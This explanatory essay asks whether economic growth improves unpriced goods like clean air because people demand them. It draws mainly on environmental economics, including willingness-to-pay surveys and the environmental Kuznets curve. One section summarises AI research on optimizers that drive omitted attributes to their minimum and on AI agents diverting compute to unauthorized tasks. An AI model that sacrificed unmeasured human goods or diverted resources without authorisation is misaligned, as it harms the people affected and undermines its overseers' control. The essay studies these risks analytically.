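# Does economic growth improve unpriced goods because people demand them, and would it still if AI systems steered production?

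## How income growth could improve goods that have no price

Economic growth is a rise in the goods and services a country produces, usually measured per person. Statisticians track it with gross domestic product (GDP), which mostly adds up what people, firms and governments buy. Much of what people care about falls outside that total because it isn't sold, including clean city air, safety at work and time off work. Yet in many countries, people gained more of all three over the same generations in which incomes rose.

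One explanation is that richer people wanted more of these goods and had the means to get them. They could turn down dangerous jobs, move away from smoke and vote for politicians who promised to deal with it. If so, the improvement depended on people having income, jobs and votes, and it might not continue in an economy where artificial intelligence (AI) systems decide much of what gets made.

An unpriced good, or amenity, is something that people value but no market sells directly. The economist Tyler Cowen prefers a measure of prosperity called Wealth Plus, which includes such goods. A commenter on the forum post *Be careful about a stubborn attachment to growth* quotes his definition, which adds leisure time, household production and environmental amenities to the value that GDP already covers.

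### Measuring a want that has no price

When people's incomes rise and prices stay the same, what they want changes. Economists call this the income effect. For bread or books, they can measure it from sales. People don't buy clean air in shops, so for such amenities economists use willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up for a stated improvement. The improvement has to be specific, such as half as much smoke for a year, because people can't put an amount on "a nicer environment".

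The income elasticity of willingness to pay is the percentage by which the amount people would pay for an improvement rises when their income rises by one per cent. At an elasticity of one, people would pay the same share of their income as they get richer. Between zero and one, the amount they would pay still grows, but more slowly than income. At zero, it doesn't change with income, so people's demand can't explain why economic growth would bring the improvement.

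An interviewee in Baillie Gifford's *Unknown quantities* (2025) describes the two main ways economists estimate these amounts. They can look at house prices, since people pay more to live near green space and clean air, or they can ask people directly. The interviewee also points to harder cases, such as beetles and soil quality, which are fundamental but which people neither like nor think about. Demand does little to protect such goods, however rich people get.

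### From a pay rise to a cleaner chimney

Four links connect growth to a better amenity: people receive the income from growth, they value the amenity more, that value reaches producers, and producers respond. Take an invented city whose output triples. Before the growth, it has 100,000 households, each with an income of $10,000 a year, and a row of mills that burn coal. Each household would pay $100 a year to halve the smoke, or $10 million in total. Halving it would cost the mills $25 million a year for filters and better fuel, which is more than the residents would pay.

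The first link is that growth must raise the incomes of the people who breathe the smoke, as it does if their household incomes triple to $30,000. If the gains go to shareholders in another country instead, the residents' willingness to pay stays at $100 and the later links don't follow.

Next, the residents have to value clean air more than they did. If the income elasticity of their willingness to pay is one, each household would now pay $300, for a total of $30 million, which is more than the filters cost. If the elasticity is one half, each would pay about $173, and the total of $17.3 million would still be too little. Two cities with identical growth could therefore end up with different air quality because their residents' willingness to pay responds differently to income.

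The third link is difficult because a household that paid a mill to fit a filter would bear the whole cost but share the cleaner air with everybody, so each household has a reason to wait for the others. Demand can still reach producers by two routes. The market route runs through wages, rents, house prices or purchases. Mill workers who can afford to be selective ask for higher pay to live under the smoke, and the owner has to offer it as long as he needs workers. Rents near the mill also lag behind, which gives landlords a reason to complain. The political route runs through votes, protest, regulation or courts. For example, residents elect a council that limits smoke, or they sue. The economists Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger called stricter environmental rules that arise this way an induced policy response.

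Finally, the mill owners have to respond. They may fit the filters, build taller chimneys that clear the air over the city but drop the soot on villages downwind, or pay the fines and carry on polluting. Their choice depends on the cost of each option and on who is in a position to complain.

Several steps in this chain depend on people having leverage. Wage pressure works because the mills need workers, and the council acts because it needs votes. If the mills ran without workers, there would be no wage pressure on them, even if the city's residents were rich.

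### Other reasons the smoke might clear

The city's air could also improve simply because cleaner technology is cheaper. If electric motors cost less to run than coal-fired boilers, the owners will switch to save money, whether or not residents want cleaner air.

Dirty industry may also move abroad. If a city's mills close and it imports its cloth instead, local air measurements improve, but the pollution has moved to where the cloth is now made, and the world's total has hardly changed. This explanation can overlap with demand, since residents who wanted cleaner air may have pushed for the strict local rules that drove the mills out.

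A third possibility is that new knowledge causes the improvement. Doctors discover that smoke kills, and the city council acts on the finding. A poorer city with the same information might have acted too, in which case the discovery caused the improvement, rather than the city's wealth.

A chart of pollution against income cannot separate these explanations, because incomes, technology and medical knowledge have tended to advance together. The timing of cleanups is more useful for this. If demand is the cause, places should clean up at similar incomes, even when they reach those incomes decades apart. If knowledge is the cause, rich and poor places should act at about the same time. If the cause is cheap clean technology, it should spread even where no rule requires it. If polluting industries have relocated, the places they left should import more goods that are dirty to produce.

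Public debate often doesn't separate the possible explanations. In *A response to the Financial Times*, Parrique (2026) quotes and responds to a column by John Burn-Murdoch. Burn-Murdoch writes that pollution levels are now falling worldwide, and he credits much of the improvement to "hard-won regulation, hand-in-hand with growth", along with solar power and batteries. "Hand-in-hand" could mean that growth produced the regulation or only that it accompanied it.

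This difference matters a lot if AI systems steer production. Any producer that wants to cut costs, whether run by people or by AI, will adopt a clean technology that is also the cheapest. But a producer run by AI is not guaranteed to make the improvements that came about because residents insisted on them.

### The omitted-attribute result

AI researchers came to this subject from a different problem, which is that designers can rarely write everything they care about into an AI system's objective. An omitted attribute is something people care about that the objective leaves out. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth lists everyday examples of incomplete objectives, such as schools measuring test scores in place of education and governments measuring GDP in place of welfare.

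Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyze what happens when a system pursues such an objective without limit. They describe the world by L attributes, each a number that measures something a person values, and the person's utility U rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state of the world s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0. The cost C also rises with every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses up part of the budget. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person acts only through a "robot", which maximizes its objective within the budget, and that objective covers only J of the attributes, fewer than L.

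Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every attribute omitted from the objective ends at its minimum. Suppose the objective includes output but omits clean air, and the air is still cleaner than the minimum. The robot could raise its score by letting the air get slightly worse and using the freed resources to produce more output, so the process has not yet converged. The objective doesn't have to penalize clean air for this to happen, because keeping the air clean uses resources without adding to the score.

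That alone does not prove that people end up worse off, since the extra output might be worth the loss. The second theorem gives conditions under which the loss outweighs the extra output and utility eventually falls below any given level. One condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. (Formally, for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set.) This condition usually holds because of diminishing returns, where the thousandth unit of output matters less than the tenth or takes more resources to produce. The other condition is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the fall in utility with a content recommendation system. Its designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being,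 but the system optimizes only the first two. Overall utility rises at first, levels off and then drops.

The condition about floors matters more than it may seem to. Neth shows this with an example in which utility is the sum of two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can go below zero, and the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. A system that maximizes happiness alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero, so utility is about 4.25. That is a fall from 6 if the system started with three units of each, but a slight rise from 4 if it started with two of each, even though all the beauty is gone. Neth also objects that the compactness condition rules out any utility function with a lower limit, although optimizing a poor measure can plainly do harm when utility has such a limit.

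Listing every attribute would not remove the problem either. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study objectives that include everything people value but weigh it wrongly. In their example, a restaurant agent cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but may still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. They prove that such objectives can exist but do not estimate how likely training is to produce one.

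Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The robot can hold constant the attributes its objective omits while it optimizes the rest, much as a factory works under a fixed limit on emissions. Or people can regularly revise the objective to include whatever they currently care about most, as voters do when the smoke gets bad. In their model, the second remedy works only if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and leaves them able to change its objective.

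### Two centuries of growth as a counterexample

The theorems seem to fit badly with the historical record. For some two hundred years, firms have pursued profit and governments have pursued output. Neither objective includes clean air, safety or leisure, yet all three improved in many countries, which should not have happened if optimizing an incomplete objective ruins whatever it leaves out.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists weaknesses she sees in the standard argument that superhuman AI systems threaten human survival. One of them, according to the forum essay *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, is the track record of corporations. The essay argues that the American and Chinese governments are a better test because they are far more powerful than any company. Both comparisons have the same weakness as guides to AI because, unlike AI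 systems, companies and governments consist of people, who breathe the air that their employers pollute.

The historical record also only partly supports the objection, because carbon dioxide built up in the atmosphere over the same two centuries. And a long run of good results does not contradict the theorems, because they describe where optimization ends up but not how long it takes to get there.

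The model leaves out growth because it keeps the budget fixed. Suppose the limit in Neth's example rises from 20 to 80. A system that maximizes happiness alone would then produce about 6.3 units of happiness and still no beauty. Total utility would be higher than the 6 that people had with three units of each, so growth would more than make up for the loss. Someone who cared about both attributes would use the same budget to get about 5.3 units of each. Growth makes it possible to have more of everything, but which goods improve depends on who chooses how to use the larger budget.

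The usual reply to the objection rests on the claim that people were steering production. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states have served human interests because they needed human participation. They note that consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of American GDP, and that payment for labour has stayed near 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. On this view, profit was never the only objective in practice, because customers, workers and voters kept adding other aims. The figures show how much the economy relied on people, but they don't show that this reliance made the air cleaner, so they don't rule out the rival explanations.

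Prices might partly steer AI systems toward useful work without anyone's attention. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter 2026) models firms whose AI agents can divert computing capacity from useful work to an unauthorized task. When the agents divert more, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful AI work then earns more profit, which gives the agents a reason to return to useful work because they put some value on profit. But in the model, diversion also raises the risk of a loss that affects everyone, and individual investors ignore their own contributions to that risk. Prices therefore protect the output that firms sell much better than they protect safety, which, like clean air, is shared by everyone.

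No economy has run without people, so nobody can test the reply directly. Researchers can instead study places where output grew while residents lacked the income, bargaining power or vote to press for what they wanted. If amenities improved as fast there as elsewhere, human steering explains less of the improvement than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, and cheap technology or new knowledge explains more.

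## When richer people want more of an unpriced good, and how much more

Demand can explain cleaner air or safer work only if people want more of these things as they get richer, and want them enough to cover the cost. Whether they do depends on how quickly other spending becomes less valuable to them as their income rises. A family that already owns two cars gives up less by spending $1,000 on a quieter street than a family that is short of food.

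### A household that can buy the amenity

Take a household that splits its income Y between ordinary consumption c and spending a on an amenity, so that c + a = Y. Suppose for now that it can buy the amenity for itself, for instance by renting a flat on that quieter street. It chooses the split that makes its utility as large as possible, where utility is

c^(1−g)/(1−g) + b ln a

(When g = 1, ln c replaces the first term.) The constant b sets how much the household cares about the amenity. The parameter g measures how fast extra consumption loses value. When consumption rises by 1 per cent, the value of one more dollar of it falls by about g per cent.

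An extra dollar of consumption adds c^(−g) to utility, and an extra dollar spent on the amenity adds b/a. If one were larger, the household could gain by moving a dollar towards it. At the best split the two are equal, which gives

a = b c^g

When consumption rises tenfold, spending on the amenity therefore rises 100-fold if g = 2, tenfold if g = 1, and about 6.3-fold if g = 0.8. The amenity's share of the household's budget grows only if g is above one. With g = 2 and b = 0.01, a household with an income of 11 spends 1 on the amenity, or 9 per cent of its income. At an income of 200 it spends 100, or half its income. If g is 0.8 and the household again starts by spending 1 out of 11, the share falls to about 6 per cent when its consumption rises tenfold.

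The dividing line is at one because the term ln a makes the value of an extra unit of the amenity fall by 1 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in the amenity. If that value fell faster, g would have to be higher for the amenity's share to grow. A high g also raises what people would pay for a lower risk of death, the amount economists use to calculate the value of a statistical life. It also makes people more likely to take a pay rise as shorter hours.

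All of this assumes that the household, rather than foreign shareholders or AI systems, gets the income from growth.

### When everyone shares the amenity

No household can buy clean air for a whole city, so getting richer can only make a household willing to pay more for an improvement. In the example, it would pay b c^g / a for one more unit of the amenity. Since the household now has no control over a and spends all its income on consumption, g is the income elasticity of its willingness to pay.

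Economists who study environmental goods often use a closely related formula. Drupp, Meya and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneous Substitutability Preferences*, write the willingness to pay for one more unit of a public good as

((1−α)/α) × (Y/E)^η

Here Y is income, E is the amount of the public good, and α is the weight that people put on private consumption. The exponent η has the same role as g. The formula also accounts for scarcity, because people would pay more for another unit when there is less of the good.

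Everyone benefits from each unit of a shared amenity, so a society has enough of it when the total its members would pay for one more unit equals the cost of that unit. Economists call this the Lindahl-Samuelson condition. A household acting alone stops buying much earlier, when the amount it would pay for one more unit equals the cost.

People can end up with far less of a shared amenity when they decide separately than when they decide together. Suppose 1,000 households each have an income of 200, with g = 2 and b = 0.01 as before, and one unit of the amenity costs 1. If they decide together, each pays 100 and all of them enjoy 100,000 units. If each decides alone, they buy only about 400 units in total, because each pays about 0.4 and relies on the others for the rest. At an income of 11, they would have bought barely more than one unit in total, so private giving does grow as people get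 richer. But it stays far below what they would choose together, and only collective action can close the gap.

### Demand and willingness to pay are different things

People often say that the environment is a luxury good, meaning that the rich want disproportionately more of it. This can be measured in two ways. The income elasticity of demand is the percentage by which people buy more of a good, at an unchanged price, when their income rises by 1 per cent. The income elasticity of willingness to pay is the percentage by which the amount they would pay for a fixed quantity rises. Only the second makes sense for a city's air, since no resident chooses how much clean air to have. Dupoux and Martinet (2022) use the second measure, calling an environmental good a luxury if willingness to pay for it rises more than proportionally with income, and inferior if willingness to pay falls as income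 rises.

The two elasticities are related, but *The Relationship between the Income Elasticities of Demand and Willingness to Pay* (Flores and Carson, 1997) showed that knowing one is not enough to determine the size of the other, or even whether it is positive. In the formula with η, for example, households that could buy the amenity at a fixed price would buy twice as much whenever their income doubled, so their income elasticity of demand is one whatever the value of η. But when the amount of the amenity doesn't change, doubling their income multiplies their willingness to pay by 1.5 if η is 0.59 and by 5.7 if η is 2.5.

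As people get richer, they can want more of a public good but be willing to pay less for it, if they need it together with another public good. A richer family might want more fish in the local lake only because it would also go boating more often. If the lake has no room for more boats, the family spends its extra money on holidays elsewhere and may be willing to pay less for fish than before. Economists cannot tell from shopping data how much people would pay for clean air, even if they know exactly how those people's purchases respond to income.

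### Estimates from surveys

Most of the evidence comes from contingent valuation surveys, which describe a specific improvement and ask people what they would pay for it, for example through a tax or a donation. *Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay* (Drupp, Turk and colleagues, 2025) is the largest analysis of such surveys. It covers ecosystem services, the benefits that people get from nature, except those sold in markets, such as food and timber.

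The search covered peer-reviewed articles in English published since 2000. Of 1,165 articles that passed a first screening, 396 gave usable figures for both respondents' average income and the average amount they would pay. These yielded 735 pairs of figures from 74 countries. Across the pairs, mean income was about $38,000 a year and mean willingness to pay was $164, in 2020 dollars.

Drupp and colleagues then regressed the logarithm of willingness to pay on the logarithm of income. The slope of this regression is the income elasticity. They controlled for differences between the surveys, including the year, how the question was asked, the form of payment and the kind of service, and gave larger surveys more weight. The estimated elasticity was 0.59, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.72.

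At that elasticity, people with ten times the income would pay 3.9 times as much for the same improvement. If the income of someone at the average rose tenfold, the share they would pay would fall from 0.4 per cent to less than 0.2 per cent. So richer people want more, as the explanation based on demand requires, but the amount they would pay rises less than in proportion to their income.

Other ways of handling the data give somewhat different numbers:

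| Estimate | Income elasticity of willingness to pay |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0.59 |
| Almost no control variables | 0.38 |
| Every estimate from surveys that offered several sizes of improvement | 0.64 |
| Air quality only | 0.52 |
| Water purification and waste treatment only | 0.43 |
| Climate regulation only | 0.76 |
| Surveys in Europe | 0.82 |
| Surveys in Asia | 0.28 |
| Quarter of the sample with the lowest incomes | 0.67 |
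| Quarter of the sample with the highest incomes | 1.91 |

The evidence for the last row is thin. The estimate's standard error is 0.54, so the true figure could be a little below one, and when Drupp and colleagues split the sample in half instead, the richer half had an elasticity of 0.71 and the poorer half 0.68. If the result held up, it would matter a great deal, because it would mean that demand for these goods speeds up once people are rich.

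All of these numbers are also hard to use for predicting the effects of growth, because they come from comparing people in different places, who differ in more than income, rather than from following the same people as they get richer. A few researchers have repeated a survey with the same population, but usually within a few years and without studying income.

### How far to trust the surveys

Respondents in a contingent valuation survey don't usually hand over any money, so they may name amounts they would never pay. This wouldn't distort the elasticity if rich and poor people exaggerated in the same proportion. Anchoring, where the amounts mentioned in the questionnaire influence people's answers, could be a bigger problem. If a cleaner and a surgeon both name a figure close to the one they have just read, the survey will understate the effect of income. Schläpfer made this argument in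 2008. Drupp and colleagues reply that nobody has tested it clearly, but they accept that anchoring would make their estimate too low.

The surveys also measure income roughly. Many only ask people to tick an income band, so analysts have to guess the average for the open-ended top band. Varying that guess changed the elasticity by less than 3 per cent. The mixture of things being valued is harder to deal with, because they range from a local wetland to a national cut in carbon emissions. People may also value a small park differently from nature as a whole, since a family that loses one wood can walk in another, but not if all the woods are gone.

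An experiment in Germany produced a very different result. Drupp, Meya and colleagues asked more than 2,000 people to divide money between income and donations that plant trees, at varying tree prices. They estimated η for each of the roughly 1,500 people whose choices were consistent enough to analyze. The median was 2.5, and a quarter of people had values above about 12. Results differed only mildly between participants who used real money and those who made hypothetical choices, so the lack of real payments in surveys may not explain the disagreement.

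Under the formula, a value of 2.5 means that people with ten times the income would pay about 316 times as much for the same improvement. A difference that large between poor and rich respondents would be hard to miss in the surveys, and it doesn't appear there. The experimental estimate also depends on inferring the effect of income from people's reactions to prices, which is valid only if the formula describes their preferences well. The surveys are more direct evidence of how growth affects demand, and their estimates of the elasticity are below one. But it matters a lot which method is right, because an elasticity above one, as in the experiment, would mean that the amount people will pay rises faster than their income.

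### If damage grows in step with output

The invented city from the previous section shows why. Before it grew, its residents would have covered 40 per cent of the filters' $25 million cost, which stayed the same when output and incomes tripled.

Suppose instead that the city triples its output by tripling the number of mills. Smoke triples too, and the filters cost $75 million. With an elasticity of 0.59, each household would pay about $191, up from $100, for a total of $19.1 million, which covers only a quarter of the cost. At an elasticity of exactly one, residents would cover 40 per cent, the same share as when they were poor. If damage and the cost of preventing it both grow in step with output, richer residents cover a larger share of the cleanup cost only if the elasticity is above one.

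This calculation leaves out scarcity. Halving pollution is a bigger improvement where the air is very dirty than where it is slightly dirty, and people would probably pay more for it. Drupp and colleagues estimate how much scarcity matters worldwide. Between 1993 and 2016, income per person grew by 1.82 per cent a year, while their index of ecosystem services fell by 1.01 per cent a year. Multiplying the gap between these two rates by the elasticity gives a rise of about 1.7 per cent a year in the value of a unit of these services. About 1.1 points of that rise come from higher incomes and 0.6 from the decline in ecosystem services.

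The index is crude. It gives equal weight to forest area, two measures of wildlife, fine-particle pollution and global warming, and a small share of species accounts for much of the decline in one of the wildlife measures. Still, most of these indicators got worse even as people's willingness to pay for nature kept rising, so greater demand was not enough to improve them.

### Unequal incomes

The elasticity also determines whether it matters who gets the income from growth. In *Income inequality and willingness to pay for environmental public goods*, Baumgärtner, Drupp and colleagues (2017) proved that inequality lowers a society's total willingness to pay for an environmental good if and only if that good and manufactured goods are substitutes. Two goods are substitutes if more of one can largely make up for less of the other, as a swimming pool might make up for a dirty river. If the environmental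 good and manufactured goods are complements, meaning that people gain little from more manufactured goods without the environmental good, inequality raises the total.

In the formula with η, the goods are substitutes when η is below one and complements when it is above one. The result follows from how willingness to pay rises with income. Suppose two households each earn $30,000 and would each pay $300 for cleaner air, and then $20,000 moves from one to the other. With an income elasticity of 0.59, the richer household would pay about $406 and the poorer one $157. The increase is smaller than the decrease, so the total falls from $600 to about $562. With an elasticity of one, the total stays at $600. With an elasticity of 2.5, it rises to almost $1,100, nearly all of it from the richer household.

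Moderate inequality therefore makes only a modest difference at the elasticity suggested by the surveys. *Income inequality and willingness to pay for public environmental goods* (2016), an earlier version of the study, reports that total willingness to pay normally responds more strongly to average income than to inequality. Extreme concentration would have a much larger effect. If a single household received the invented city's entire income, it would pay less than 1 per cent of what the 100,000 households would have paid together, assuming an elasticity of 0.59 still applied at that income.

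According to a University of Freiburg press release on the 2017 study, for many of nature's services the available data fit the case of substitutes at current levels of consumption. If so, adding up what people would pay undervalues nature in an unequal society. Meya, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2020), in *Inequality and the Value of Public Natural Capital*, found the same pattern for long-lasting public goods, as long as the inequality is between people living at the same time.

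These totals give more weight to households that would pay more, but in an election each voter has one vote. With an elasticity of 2.5, the two households together would pay more after the transfer, but the poorer one would pay only $19. A council elected by many households like the poorer one would have little reason to spend on clean air, even though the city's total willingness to pay had risen. Inequality could then strengthen demand through the market route but weaken it through the political route.

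### Cheaper cleaning in a bigger economy

The calculation for the city also assumed that three times as much smoke costs three times as much to clean up. If large-scale cleaning is cheaper per unit, pollution might fall as a country grows even if its people have not become keener on clean air. Andreoni and Levinson (2001) built a model in which this happens, in *The simple analytics of the environmental Kuznets curve*. The curve in the title is the claimed pattern in which pollution first rises and then falls as income per person grows.

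Their simplest model has one person, who divides resources M between consumption C and cleaning effort E. Utility is C − zP, where P is pollution and z is how much the person dislikes each unit of it. Pollution is

P = C − C^α E^β

Each unit of consumption creates one unit of pollution, and the second term is the amount that cleaning removes. That amount depends on the cleaning effort and on how much pollution there is to clean. When z = 1, the person does best by spending a fixed share of resources, β/(α+β), on cleaning. Consumption, cleaning effort and the pollution created then all grow in proportion to M, while the pollution removed grows in proportion to M^(α+β).

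If α + β is greater than one, cleaning has increasing returns to scale, so doubling both the dirt and the effort removes more than twice as much dirt. Removal eventually catches up with creation. With α = β = 0.75, for example, pollution rises from 0.125 when M is 0.5 to a peak of about 0.15 when M is 0.9, then falls to 0.10 when M is 1.5 and to zero when M is 2. If α + β equals one, pollution rises in proportion to income, and if it is less than one, pollution rises faster than income.

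The person in the model would pay the same amount, z, to remove a unit of pollution at any income, so the income elasticity of willingness to pay is zero. The curve still appears, which makes the model a real alternative to the explanation based on demand. Andreoni and Levinson also prove a more general version that allows for other preferences.

The model still depends on demand. If z were zero, the person would spend nothing on cleaning, and pollution would rise with income without limit. With increasing returns, people don't need to care more about pollution as they get richer, but whoever decides how much to spend on cleaning has to care about it to some degree.

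Andreoni and Levinson illustrate increasing returns with the example of sweeping a floor. With twice the dust and twice the hours, a sweeper working at the same pace covers twice the area and picks up twice as much from each part of it, so he removes four times as much dust. They also cite engineering estimates from the US Environmental Protection Agency that removing 90 per cent of the sulphur dioxide from burning high-sulphur coal cost 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour at a 25-megawatt boiler and 0.8 cents at a 1,000-megawatt one. Richer countries also tend to have larger oil-fired power plants and refineries, which would let them take advantage of such savings.

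Their last piece of evidence is that, between 1977 and 1994, larger industries in US states spent less on pollution control per dollar of output. This evidence is weaker because an industry might spend less by cleaning less. They try to rule that out by controlling for how costly each state's rules were compared with the national average, and the pattern remains.

Other economists have disputed the theory. According to *A note on 'the simple analytics of the Environmental Kuznets Curve'* (2006), increasing returns in cleaning are not enough; they must also exceed the returns to scale in creating pollution. Andreoni and Levinson's model assumes that pollution before cleaning grows only in proportion to consumption. If it grew faster, cleaning might never catch up. Brock and Taylor argue in *The Green Solow model* (2010) that existing theories fit the data on cleaning costs and emissions poorly.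 They propose that cleaning technology improves steadily while economic growth slows as countries accumulate capital. Emissions rise while the economy grows faster than the technology improves, and fall when it grows more slowly.

Andreoni and Levinson reject the conclusion that governments can rely on growth alone to deal with pollution. When they add more people to the model, each person ignores the harm to everyone else. Pollution still rises and then falls as income grows, but there is too much of it at every income, for the same reason that the 1,000 households bought so little of their shared amenity. The model also sets no limit on how rich a country may have to become before its pollution falls.

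Returns to scale and political demand may also work together. Lai and Yang (2014), in *Scale Effect Versus Induced Policy Response in the Environmental Kuznets Curve*, combined them in a model of water pollution in the United States. Without some returns to scale, pollution would start to fall only at an unreasonably high income. But returns to scale alone could not explain why pollution fell when it did, so the model also had to include the stricter rules that richer citizens demand. Returns to scale were also important to that policy response, likely in part because voters more readily support a strict rule when each unit of cleanup costs less.

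The result comes from a model of one country, and comparisons of water pollution under different political institutions have mixed results. Paudel, Lin and Pandit cite a 2013 study by Lin and Liscow, which found that political institutions had a significant effect on five of eleven water pollutants.

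## City air and rivers in rich and poor countries

Surveys can estimate what people would pay for cleaner air, but to find out whether they get it, economists compare pollution readings from countries with different incomes. The best-known comparison is Grossman and Krueger's *Economic Growth and the Environment* (1994).

They had started this work in 1991, during an argument about the North American Free Trade Agreement. Environmentalists said that the growth it would bring would damage Mexico's environment. The two economists answered that several pollutants peaked at roughly the income Mexico had already reached, so further growth should help. Stern (2015), in *The environmental Kuznets curve after 25 years*, recounts how the World Bank popularized the idea that pollution rises and then falls as countries grow richer in 1992. That year the economist Wilfred Beckerman wrote that getting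 rich was the best way for most countries to get a decent environment, and probably the only one. The curve is named after Simon Kuznets, who had suggested that income inequality follows the same pattern.

### Fourteen measures of pollution

The readings came from the Global Environmental Monitoring System (GEMS), which the World Health Organization and the United Nations sponsored. Grossman and Krueger used three measures of city air (sulphur dioxide, smoke and heavier particles). The other eleven measures were of river water. Four related to oxygen (dissolved oxygen, biological and chemical oxygen demand, and nitrates), two were counts of bacteria (faecal and total coliform), and five were levels of metals (lead, cadmium, arsenic, mercury and nickel). For sulphur dioxide they had 1,352 annual readings from 239 sites in 42 countries, taken between 1977 and 1988. For smoke they had only 488,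 from 19 countries.

They fitted the same kind of equation to each measure:

pollution = β₁G + β₂G² + β₃G³ + β₄L + β₅L² + β₆L³ + other factors

G is a country's income per person in the year of the reading, and L is its average over the previous three years. The equation includes both because a boom adds smoke at once, while voters and governments take longer to respond to higher incomes. The squared and cubed terms allow pollution to change direction twice as income rises. The other factors include the year and features of the site, such as whether it is on the coast.

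Harbaugh, Levinson and Wilson (2002), in *Reexamining the Empirical Evidence for an Environmental Kuznets Curve*, reproduced the estimates for sulphur dioxide, which show how the equation produces a curve. If a country's income has been steady, G and L are equal and the income terms add up to

13.5G − 2.19G² + 0.083G³

with G in thousands of dollars and pollution in micrograms per cubic metre. The slope of this curve is 13.5 − 4.38G + 0.25G², which is zero when G is about 4 and again when it is about 13.5. Pollution therefore rises until income reaches about $4,000, falls until about $13,500 and then rises again. At an income of $10,000, another $1,000 goes with about 5.3 micrograms less sulphur dioxide, compared with an average reading of 33.

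The published turning point for sulphur dioxide was at an income of about $4,050 in 1985 dollars, or roughly three times as much in today's money. Smoke peaked at about $6,150 and nitrates at about $10,500. Heavier particles declined from the start as income rose. For most of the measures, pollution began to fall before income reached $8,000. Total coliform, however, rose in the richer countries, even though faecal coliform, which is part of the same count, fell there.

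Torras and Boyce (1998), in *Income, inequality, and pollution*, point out that 12 of the 14 measures appeared to follow the environmental Kuznets curve, but that eight of those 12 got worse again at higher incomes. This second turn received less attention, although some industrial countries had already passed those incomes. A cubic equation can bend at its ends for purely mathematical reasons, so the upturn may not be real, but the same doubt applies to other parts of the curve.

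### The induced policy response

This kind of equation is called a reduced form. It relates income to pollution without describing the steps between them, so Grossman and Krueger could estimate the overall relationship without data on laws or technology, but they could not test what caused it.

They thought the strongest link between income and pollution was an induced policy response, in which richer citizens demand stricter rules. They noted that richer countries with cleaner air and rivers also had stricter standards and enforced them better. Their explanation predicts this, but governments might also have adopted the rules for other reasons, such as new medical evidence. They warned that there was "nothing at all inevitable" about the relationships they had found.

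Their estimates suggest that income was not the only cause. At any given income, sulphur dioxide fell by about 1.4 micrograms a year, or some 15 micrograms between 1977 and 1988. Their curve shows a fall of about the same size when income per person rises from $8,000 to $11,000. Because the fall over time occurred without any change in income, cheaper technology or new knowledge explains it more easily than an income effect does.

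### Political freedom, literacy and inequality

People in richer countries may press harder for clean air because they want it more, or because they have more power to get it. Torras and Boyce try to separate the two. They describe governments as choosing the amount of pollution that maximizes

Σ pᵢbᵢ

where bᵢ is person i's net benefit from the polluting activity and pᵢ is that person's power over policy. The net benefit is negative for someone who breathes the smoke but gains little from the mill. If everyone has the same power, the government chooses what a cost-benefit analysis would recommend.

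In the invented city, the richer residents would pay $30 million a year to halve the smoke if their elasticity were one, and the filters would cost the mills $25 million. If the residents and the mill owners have equal power, the council orders the filters. But if the council counts a dollar lost by the owners as 1.5 times a dollar gained by the residents, the owners' loss counts as $37.5 million, which is more than the residents' gain, so the council doesn't order them. If the residents have no power, they can't get filters through politics, however rich they are.

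Torras and Boyce expect the people who benefit most from pollution to be rich, because they own more of the firms and buy more of the products. Rich people also dislike smoke, but they can move to a cleaner district or take holidays elsewhere. Torras and Boyce therefore expect more pollution where power is less equal.

To test this, they needed something to stand in for power. They used the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality, along with adult literacy and a score from 0 to 12 for political rights and civil liberties. They added these to an equation containing income and applied it to five of the GEMS measures, plus the shares of each country's population with safe water and sanitation. They also allowed the effects to differ between countries above and below $5,000 per person. In the poorer group, the results were:

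| Measure | More equal incomes | Higher literacy | More rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide | Cleaner | Cleaner | Cleaner |
| Smoke | Cleaner | No clear effect | Cleaner |
| Heavier particles | Dirtier | Cleaner | Cleaner |
| Dissolved oxygen in rivers | Worse | Better | Better |
| Faecal coliform | No clear effect | No clear effect | Cleaner |
| Access to safe water | Better | No clear effect | No clear effect |
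| Access to sanitation | No clear effect | Better | No clear effect |

Each additional point on the rights score was associated with 5.2 micrograms less sulphur dioxide, 6.2 less smoke and 16.7 less of the heavier particles. When the equation included all three proxies for power, income no longer had a statistically significant effect on smoke or heavier particles. This suggests that part of income's apparent effect came from the education and freedom that often accompany it.

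Rights mattered less in the richer group of countries, where they were associated with less smoke and faecal coliform but also with less oxygen in rivers. They had no clear effect on the other four measures.

The test has several weaknesses. The literacy figures are from 1992 and the rights scores from 1995, while the GEMS readings run from 1977 to 1991, so a country that became a democracy in 1990 counts as free for years when it wasn't. Each country also has only one score, so the 1,188 sulphur dioxide readings provide far fewer than 1,188 independent comparisons. Torras and Boyce also doubt the inequality figures, which show Peru as more equal than Costa Rica.

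Harbaugh and colleagues had a democracy score for every year, so they could compare each monitoring site with itself over time. In their main versions, each extra point on a ten-point scale was associated with 3.1 to 3.6 micrograms less sulphur dioxide. Moving from the bottom of the scale to the top would then mean a fall of more than 30 micrograms, compared with an average reading of 49. This is better evidence for the political route, although countries that become democracies often change in other ways. In eastern Europe, heavy industry shrank at about the same time as one-party rule ended. The analysis of only countries with incomes above $8,000 left out the democracy score, probably because it hardly changed in those countries, so the result is weak evidence on whether democracy keeps the air clean in places that are already rich and free.

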